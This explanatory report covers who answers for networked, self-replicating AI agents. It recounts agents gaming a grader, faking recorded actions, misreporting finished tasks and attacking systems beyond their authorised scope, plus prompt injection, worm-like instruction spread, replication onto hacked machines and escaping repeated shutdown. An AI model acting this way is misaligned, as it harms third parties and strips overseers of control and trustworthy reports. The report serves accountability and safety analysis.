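# Who answers for networked, self-replicating AI agents, and who may switch them on and off

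## What are these agents, and why is it hard to say who answers for them?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, use tools and act in repeated steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Private users have them check in to flights or manage online accounts. Some agents run around the clock on a home computer or a rented server, exchange messages with strangers' agents, start other agents, and act on whatever text they come across. When such an agent does damage, several people and firms have usually contributed, and often none of those involved intended the damage or saw it happen.

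### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, divides the surrounding software into two parts. The "harness" turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new text. The "scaffold" gives the model access to particular tools, to memory and to outside services.

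Together they produce a loop of planning, acting and observing. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The model writes a plan and a search request, and the software runs the search and returns the fares as text. The model picks one and requests a booking. If the payment fails, the model receives the error message in the next round and tries something else. The user chose the goal, but nobody wrote the steps in advance.

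The model usually keeps nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding software stores whatever lasts, such as notes, passwords and unfinished tasks, and supplies it to the model each time. Stopping an agent therefore means stopping that software or cutting off something it depends on.

An agent runs continuously when a timer or an event, rather than a person, starts each round. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that appeared in January 2026. The program stays active in the background and works through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. Users who connect it to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, add an instruction to the checklist to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. Whoever edits that file can change the behavior of every connected agent within half an hour, without any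 action by the owners. More than 120,000 agents posted on the site during the 40-day study.

It is uncertain how many of them ran unattended. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But unattended agents would produce the same pattern if they ran on laptops that go to sleep at night.

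### Open connections, untrusted text and weak limits

Agents can affect each other through any channel they share, not just messages. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When a Claude model was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans kept telling them there was no list. Testing any one of these models alone would have missed this failure. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents behave with one another.

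An agent that reads emails, web pages or other agents' posts takes in text that its deployer (the person or organisation that set it running) does not control. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as if its deployer had given them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber-security agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

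Engineers solved SQL injection, an older problem of this sort, by making databases handle commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text. Developers can train it to prioritize the deployer's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an essay from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The essay calls the model a confusable deputy, meaning a program that outsiders without authority can persuade to use its authority for them. As the Australian guidance explains, this creates a problem for investigators because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

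The best figures on how often such attacks succeed come from a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even a 0.5% rate is poor protection for an agent that reads continuously, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, about 140 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP was still calling the problem "unresolved" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

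It therefore matters what kind of limit an agent has. Many limits are only instructions to the model. A deployer writes "never spend more than 50 dollars", the model mostly complies, and nothing stops it when it doesn't. Injected text can override the instruction, since both reach the model the same way. An enforced limit sits outside the model, in agent software that refuses to pass on a larger payment or in a bank that declines it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between training drivers and installing traffic lights or speed cameras. It also matters who runs the enforcing software. Someone running open-source agent software at home can delete any limit it contains, but cannot delete the bank's.

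Some rough evidence comes from Moltbook. On 8 February 2026, the site limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. General advice to upvote good posts, by contrast, had no effect until it became a step in the half-hourly checklist. After a written ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum, daily crypto posts there fell by 83%, but within two weeks they made up 53% of the forum's posts, a larger share than before the ban.

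Their data only partly support their conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. Posting fell by 48% after a checklist redesign that included a new sentence against posting "just because it's been a while", which is itself a written instruction. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts on their first day under a supposed cap of three, so either the site enforced the cap loosely or the study counted days differently. Written instructions can evidently change how a whole population of agents behaves, but they cannot stop somebody who wants to get round them.

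### Four kinds of replication

People use "self-replicating" for four different processes. The most ordinary is an agent starting sub-agents to split up a task, as commercial coding tools do. The sub-agents normally run under the same deployer's accounts as the parent. But if the deployer shuts down the parent and the software does not pass the signal on, the sub-agents keep working with nobody watching.

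An agent may also copy its own program, along with its settings and passwords, to another machine. The copy is small and easy to make, but it still has to call a model that runs elsewhere, usually on a company's servers.

That dependence ends if the agent also copies the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only when the weights, application code and runtime environment all move to new machines without human supervision. Self-replication requires access to the weights, which anyone has for openly published models, and enough computing power on the new machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether agents could self-replicate by breaking into a server.

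Instructions can spread between agents without any software being copied. *SOK* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents' data and tools, describes a loop in which one agent reads a text with hidden instructions and repeats them in its own output, which a second agent later reads. This requires no software flaw, because each agent uses only the permissions it already has. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes instructions designed so that one infected agent's output contains everything needed to infect the next. The number of agents stays the same, but more and more of them, belonging to different people, work for whoever wrote the instructions.

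| What multiplies | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | The deployer, if the software logs them; the firm serving the model, as extra traffic | The deployer; the firm serving the model, by closing the account |
| The agent program | The owner of the new machine; the firm serving the model, through the copy's calls | Either of these, if it recognises the copy |
| Program and weights together | The owner of the new machine; perhaps its cloud or network provider | The same parties, one machine at a time; the model's developer has no switch |
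| Instructions | Each deployer, for its own agent; a shared platform, if the text passes through it | Each deployer, for its own agent; the platform, by deleting the text it hosts |

The original deployer appears in only two of the four rows, and in the last only for its own agent.

### Who could answer

In an invented example, a dental practice uses an agent to handle its inbox. A message with hidden instructions arrives, and the agent emails patient records to a stranger. Many people and firms are involved. A developer trained the model, an agent-software maker wrote the program that connects it to the inbox, and an infrastructure provider rents out the server. The practice is the deployer, somebody wrote the message, and the patients are the victims. *AI Agents are not ready*, a position paper, adds that the user, the model's provider, the platform and the tools all steer the agent at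 once, each with its own preferences.

Everyday speech often treats four ideas as one, but they differ in this case. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose acts or omissions helped produce the leak, which includes nearly everyone in the chain. Practical control belongs to whoever could have prevented the leak or can stop it now. The software maker could have required approval for outgoing attachments, and the server's owner, who knew nothing about the message, can shut the server down. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the practice may well be liable even if nobody there could have spotted the trap. Accountability is wider. It means being identifiable as the one who must explain what happened, correct it and bear the sanctions. Whoever wrote the message deserves most of the blame but is accountable to no one if nobody can find them.

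This list leaves out the agent itself because it is not a legal entity and has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that institutions trust human operators partly because a bad decision can damage the operator's own future, which puts pressure on the operator before the decision. Engineers can retrain or delete a model after a failure, but that prospect did not influence the model's choice of action. The sanctions fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben notes that when an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, no human directed each step, but humans had set the objective, weakened the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed.

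Firms tend to place responsibility on the user. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of an agent product, which assured customers that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before important actions. That is partly true for someone watching the screen, but it means little when the agent works overnight, and a user who approves each step has not necessarily approved the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives an example from Amazon, where engineers had authorised a coding tool to help with code. The tool deleted and recreated a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage that nobody had authorised.

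Attempts to work out afterwards who caused a harm can also fail, in three ways that Reid and colleagues distinguish. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but the decisive step is still hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions by many agents. Better logging helps with the first two but not the third. An operator who wants to hide has an even easier option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one person can cheaply run a fleet of agents and deny owning any of them.

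### Three settings

How serious these problems are depends on where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

"Singular governance" means that one organisation runs every agent, as when a company uses several to process insurance claims. The organisation can log everything, name a responsible employee for each agent and shut the whole system down. "Federated governance" covers agents of several organisations that have accepted common rules, for instance on a marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents, so any control over the whole system has to come from the agreement or the marketplace operator. In "open environments", such as the public internet, no one governs the whole system. An agent may not know whether it is dealing with a person or a program, or whom the other party works for, and no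 one has the authority to order all the agents to stop.

A deployer's choice of where to run its agent determines the setting, however capable the agent is. The deployer can also move into a different setting without noticing. For example, a company that builds a customer-service agent for human callers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer sends their own agent instead. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that most businesses still used only internal tools or tightly restricted agents. Consumers were the main users of open-ended agents, and they don't need a compliance department's approval to switch them on.

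For any such agent, we need to ask who answers for the harm it does and who may switch it on or off. The activation right is the authority to decide that an agent or a class of agents may start running, and under what limits. The shutdown right is the authority to halt agents already running, including other people's. The party that answers for the harm may not be the one that holds these rights. A cloud provider can often halt an agent even when it has no duty to repair the damage, and a deployer may owe compensation for harm done by copies it can no longer reach.

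## What happened when agents ran with few limits?

Between January and August 2026, agents with few enforced limits caused trouble on a social network, in a laboratory experiment and inside the testing systems of two AI companies. In each case it matters who noticed the trouble, who stopped the agents and who had to answer for them.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

An OpenClaw agent can reach whatever its owner's computer can reach. On a personal machine, that means all local files, credentials and services by default, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The agent can also edit its own operating instructions, which are stored in ordinary text files. If it saves a bad instruction there, the model receives that instruction again on every run.

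Owners who connected such an agent to Moltbook let it read strangers' posts around the clock while it had access to all of this. Attackers could also get in through "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend OpenClaw and that users share on a repository called ClawHub. By May, attackers had planted hundreds of malicious models and skills on ClawHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to Creative Collaboration's *Hugging Face and ClawHub compromised with hundreds of malicious AI models* (2026). Anyone who installs a malicious skill gives its author some of the agent's access.

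Moltbook was also badly protected. Around the start of February, the security firm Wiz found that outsiders could read the site's database, including the login tokens of about 1.5 million agents. Anyone with a token could post as that agent, and other agents would read the post. The operator fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it.

The same database linked those 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. We can't tell from either number how many agents were really running. Shapira and colleagues cite 2.6 million registrations in the site's first weeks, far more than the number of agents researchers saw posting. Accounts are free to create and need not have a working agent behind them. The number of people is more useful for accountability, because holding 17,000 people responsible is feasible, provided that somebody can tell which agent belongs to whom and that an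 email address leads to a real person.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, and new terms of service made users responsible for whatever their agents do. That seems fair when an owner tells an agent to flood a forum with advertising, but less fair when the agent is following the instruction file on Moltbook's server, which the company controls and most owners will never look at. The terms also bind only the people who accepted them, so liability law determines how they affect an outsider's claim for damages.

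An outside firm noticed the exposed database, the site's operator fixed it, and the new owner then made users responsible for future trouble.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Outsiders can't easily see what an agent on Moltbook did between its posts. Shapira and colleagues built a smaller setting where they could watch the agents. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks on isolated virtual machines, four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, permanent storage and a place on a chat server. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes to try to break them. Most people who could talk to a given agent had no authority over it.

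The study documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in wasteful loops, and used so many resources that a service stopped working. An impostor could pass as an owner. Other cases concern harm to an agent, an outsider corrupting an agent, unsafe practices that spread between agents, and libel that agents shared with each other. One concerns values that the provider built into the model and the owner did not choose.

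In the study's opening case, someone other than the agent's owner wanted it to keep a piece of information confidential, which came to mean deleting an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client. It could then no longer use its email, but the information may well have still been there, and the agent did not properly check.

In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed they had not. People in this study noticed because they were checking, but an owner who relied on the agent's reports would not have found out.

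The results don't include failure rates because the testers were looking for single counterexamples, and twenty people with two weeks could be expected to find some. The study also describes five attempts to cause trouble that did not work as planned. For example, agents refused to help fake the sender of an email and resisted one attempt at manipulation. The agents were also not especially independent. People prompted most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and even an agent with orders to act on its own kept asking for instructions. Much of the trouble came from agents following instructions from the wrong person.

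Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at that level can carry out a sub-task such as sending an email, but it cannot reliably recognise when a situation is beyond its abilities and hand the decision to its owner. Yet these agents had the permissions of a system administrator.

The study calls the question of who bears responsibility for downstream harm unresolved, and it uses "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, not of the agent. The mail case shows why the question is hard to settle, since three parties contributed to the outcome. A non-owner made the request. The owner had given the agent unrestricted control of a machine but no tool for deleting an email. The provider had trained a model that treated a stranger's request as a reason to act. Holding only the owner responsible would put all the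 blame on someone who was not in the conversation.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Six agents on isolated machines could damage little beyond their own accounts. But in July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands at once on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its commercial products. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

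The first public account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that two reports of 26 August superseded this account. One was OpenAI's technical report, and the other was by three investigators working for METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behavior in AI systems. These investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had met on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

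Impossible tasks set this off. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with no legitimate way to solve a task looked for ways to cheat. They came across traces of other agents on a shared server that supplied software packages, and began leaving notes there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task.

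They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But some agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and from then on they assumed in their written reasoning that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. The attack on Hugging Face was largely a search for information about this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The two reports describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to sort 100 agents that joined during the peak hour by motive. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough because the investigators had no time to check the AI's sorting closely.

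The agents did real damage. They ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. The timeline, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, shows what the agents did alongside how people responded.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves a note on the shared server, asking other agents for a missing file | |
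| 26 May | Some reach the internet without permission | Around this time an OpenAI team sees the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gain administrator rights over the server | An alert goes off; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their traffic makes the server fail | OpenAI's security staff find the break-in, rebuild the server and allow the tests to resume |
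| 8–13 July | They regain internet access, start a new message board and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks the agents out |
| 13–19 July | They turn back to OpenAI's own systems and take over a research cluster | Hugging Face announces the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI acts on a new alert, stops the tests, finds the link to Hugging Face and discloses it |

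OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs several times. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the break-in of 5 July were unaware of this. If both statements are right, somebody in the company knew the decisive fact before the tests resumed, but it never reached the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says "should have".

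Wijk and colleagues used software to search all the agents' transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which went through with it. Some agents declined to take part in the attack. One agent, when another asked for its consent, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access because it considered this social engineering.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected it, and staff shut out the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. When staff tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff had to use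 an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

But Hugging Face deserves only part of the credit for ending the attack. The biggest single reduction came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later, it protected only its own systems, and agents went on breaking into OpenAI's for another six days.

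The two companies found the connection almost by chance. Until 20 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer. That day, OpenAI's staff came across Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the story.

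Even with full control of its own machines, OpenAI needed time to switch everything off. It blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July. On 29 July its staff found one more version still running.

OpenAI has since explained in detail what happened and begun to correct it. It locked away the research model, paused some training, and wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The consequences OpenAI describes, such as delays to its research, are self-imposed rather than outside sanctions.

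OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after it had seen this kind of behavior and improved its monitors in response, so the estimate probably overstates how well they work.

The public has only OpenAI's account of why people let the run continue, and the outside investigation cannot settle the question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and accepted no payment beyond free use of the company's models. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. Most importantly,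 their terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models were playing a hacking game and had been told it was a simulation with no internet connection. They could reach the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment that an outside firm provided.

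Anthropic had to go back through old records to find the six runs out of 141,006, and that is more troubling than the rate of about one in 23,500. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. They learned of the intrusion only because the company responsible went looking and chose to tell them. They might still not know if OpenAI had kept quiet nine days earlier.

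Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner and suspended its cybersecurity tests while it improved the controls (Valverde, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). This explanation leaves unclear how much responsibility each firm bears. A victim would have difficulty working that out, since it has no access to the contract or the test logs.

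The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not make an industry pattern. Another case became public on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration, and again without its usual safeguards against hacking.

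### Were the agents "rogue"?

Newspapers mostly describe these agents as "rogue". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) is typical, and The Guardian had used "went rogue" the day after OpenAI's first disclosure. The objection to the word is that it makes the agent the culprit and the firm a victim of its own product, which hides the firm's choices.

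The objection is strong in OpenAI's case. The company trained the model to persist, gave it tasks that could not be solved, removed the filters, did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests, and resumed the tests after a break-in it had not fully understood. Its own review of the training records found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, which makes a model more likely to do so again. On this evidence, OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model part of the behavior described in headlines as rogue.

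But the firm's choices don't fully describe what happened either, because the agents did things that ordinary faulty software does not do. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked some of the recorded actions while testing ways to deceive the grader.

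Later evidence also undermines gentler descriptions of what happened. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts published a month later show that a great many of them did. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" is accurate about OpenAI, which did not intend an attack, but it does not describe what the agents did, which was organised and took days.

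The word fits other cases poorly. According to Anthropic, the models in its three cases attacked real companies because they had been instructed to attack something and told that everything they could reach was fake. The agent that disabled its email was trying to do what it had been asked. A Moltbook agent that acts on a planted instruction is working as built. Its owner connected it to strangers' text, and the site passed that text on.

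It is therefore fair to call agents "rogue" when they act against instructions they have correctly restated, as many of OpenAI's did, but the word is a poor guide to who should answer for their actions. An insurer or regulator who took the headline literally would look for the fault in the model and have no reason to ask who decided on 27 June that the run could continue.

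## Can agents copy themselves beyond their deployer's reach?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment, but they still depended on OpenAI, which was running their models and could switch those models off. An agent beyond its deployer's reach would need a model, a machine and a source of money that the deployer does not control.

Researchers have seen agents copy models, including their weights, onto test machines. It is much less certain whether such copies would last on the public internet. In October, Zhou and Freeman warned on Anthropic's behalf that small models may be months away from self-replicating on household devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Saxton quotes a more cautious line from the same work: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (*A language model on the computer that runs my lights*,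 2026).

### From a bank account to a running copy

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named this worry "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an agent's ability to acquire resources, create copies of itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. To keep replicating without human help, an agent would have to obtain money, accounts, computing power and a model, then start a copy and keep it running.

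An agent can avoid renting machines by breaking into other people's, and it doesn't need to steal the weights if it runs on an openly published model. An agent that copies only its own program doesn't need a copy of the weights, but it still depends on the model's host.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests, to measure these abilities separately. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

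An average of 60% is a poor guide to how often an agent would complete the whole sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of five steps and could try each only once, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Agents can often try again, which improves the odds, but a real bank may block a customer after one suspicious attempt. The tests also simplify the real tasks, and outside a laboratory the agent would have to avoid detection throughout. AISI therefore thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

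AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate of its own accord. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI had no evidence at the time of any model trying to do this.

### Starting a copy

Early experiments on self-copying set agents an easy task. In 2024, researchers told agents running on local machines to start a second instance of themselves. The agents had no security to get past, so the task was close to installing software. More than half of ten attempts succeeded, and one failed because the agent shut down its own process by mistake.

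*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, describes a test in which an agent also had to break into the machine it copied itself to. It had to find and exploit a weakness in a web application on that machine, then start a working model there along with its own software and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

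These two installed copies of Qwen, a model its Chinese developer publishes openly, rather than copies of themselves. Their own weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Qwen is worse at hacking than Opus. When Qwen models did the whole job themselves, a version with 122 billion parameters (individual weights) succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts, and a newer version with only 27 billion succeeded in 33%.

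A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. The number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one successor on average before somebody removes it. The success rate multiplied by the number of attempts per copy must therefore exceed one, which takes at least four attempts at a 33% success rate and 17 at 6%.

These rates come from easy targets. Live in the Future, a website that covered the study, points out that a competent administrator would have patched the vulnerable applications. The researchers had also told the agents to replicate, and the agents' software approved every command automatically.

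Patching may be a weaker defence against such agents than against older worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm like WannaCry relies on fixed weaknesses, and it stops spreading once people patch them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm in which an agent devises a separate attack for each machine it encounters, so no single patch would stop it. The worm spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices, and ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over.

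### Keeping it running

A copy does limited harm if someone soon deletes it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test of what agents do when they are repeatedly shut down. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines and was instructed to keep that service available, while an automated process kept reducing the number of running instances. The agent could start more instances in the same group, which the process would then cut again, but the test counted an escape only if the agent set up a separate group that the process did not touch.

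Of the 21 models and variants, 18 started new instances in at least some runs, but only seven escaped. The table lists those seven and two that never escaped.

| Model | Started a new instance | Escaped | Went for more than three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 90% | 40% | 50% |
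| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Many agents kept enlarging the group that the process was shrinking. Others escaped but didn't realise they had finished. One tried to create the same new group twice, and another set up an extra new group after seeing the old one still shrinking. An agent that can't tell when it is done may use far more machines than it needs.

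The agents were allowed to start new groups and told to keep the service running, so the escape rates mostly measure competence. An earlier version of the test is more worrying because the threat of a shutdown led some models to replicate despite instructions not to.

Some of the copies also do not meet the Shanghai researchers' own definition of self-replication, which requires a model to copy its weights. Claude and GPT-4o cannot have done so, because their developers do not release the weights. The results probably understate what current models can do, because the newest model tested dates from May 2025, even though the results appeared in February 2026.

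Zhou and Freeman looked at cheap, unmonitored devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes.

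The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices inside a firewalled network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. But the imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it.

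Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about hacking, since nobody had to break in. He is also largely right about self-replication, since the model directing the process could not have run on the devices it reached. But "no agency" seems too strong, because the models had to work out how to run software on unfamiliar hardware.

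The warning therefore depends on a forecast that small models will improve. Models under 30 billion parameters can complete the individual steps but struggle with the whole sequence, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and call this a rough estimate.

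Whether an agent can copy itself onto cheap devices depends a lot on the size of its model. GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, has 358 billion parameters. It would need about 200 TV boxes if each held as many parameters as in the TV-box experiment. The models that fit on a single cheap device today are far less capable. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

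### Money without an account holder

A copy on a rented server lasts only as long as someone pays the rent. A bank account has a named holder, and the bank can freeze it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can create cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that payments are irreversible. Whoever has an account's secret key controls the money in it, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. An agent with a key and enough money could keep paying for its server after its deployer loses interest or dies.

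Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to find out which of these dangers are realistic. They also discuss hardware that can hide a running program and its data from outsiders. A host that rented out such hardware might not know what programs were running on it.

An agent that held the key to a cryptocurrency account would still have to earn, receive or steal money at least as fast as it spent it, and every copy on a rented machine would add another bill. If the copies shared a key, anyone who broke into one of them could empty the account for all. Blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, do not keep transactions confidential by default, so investigators may be able to trace the agent's payments.

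Changing virtual currency into dollars is another weak point for the agent. American guidance from 2013 exempts ordinary users of virtual currency from the rules for money transmitters but applies those rules to exchanges. The server's owner can still turn the agent off, however it pays.

### Would copies survive in the wild?

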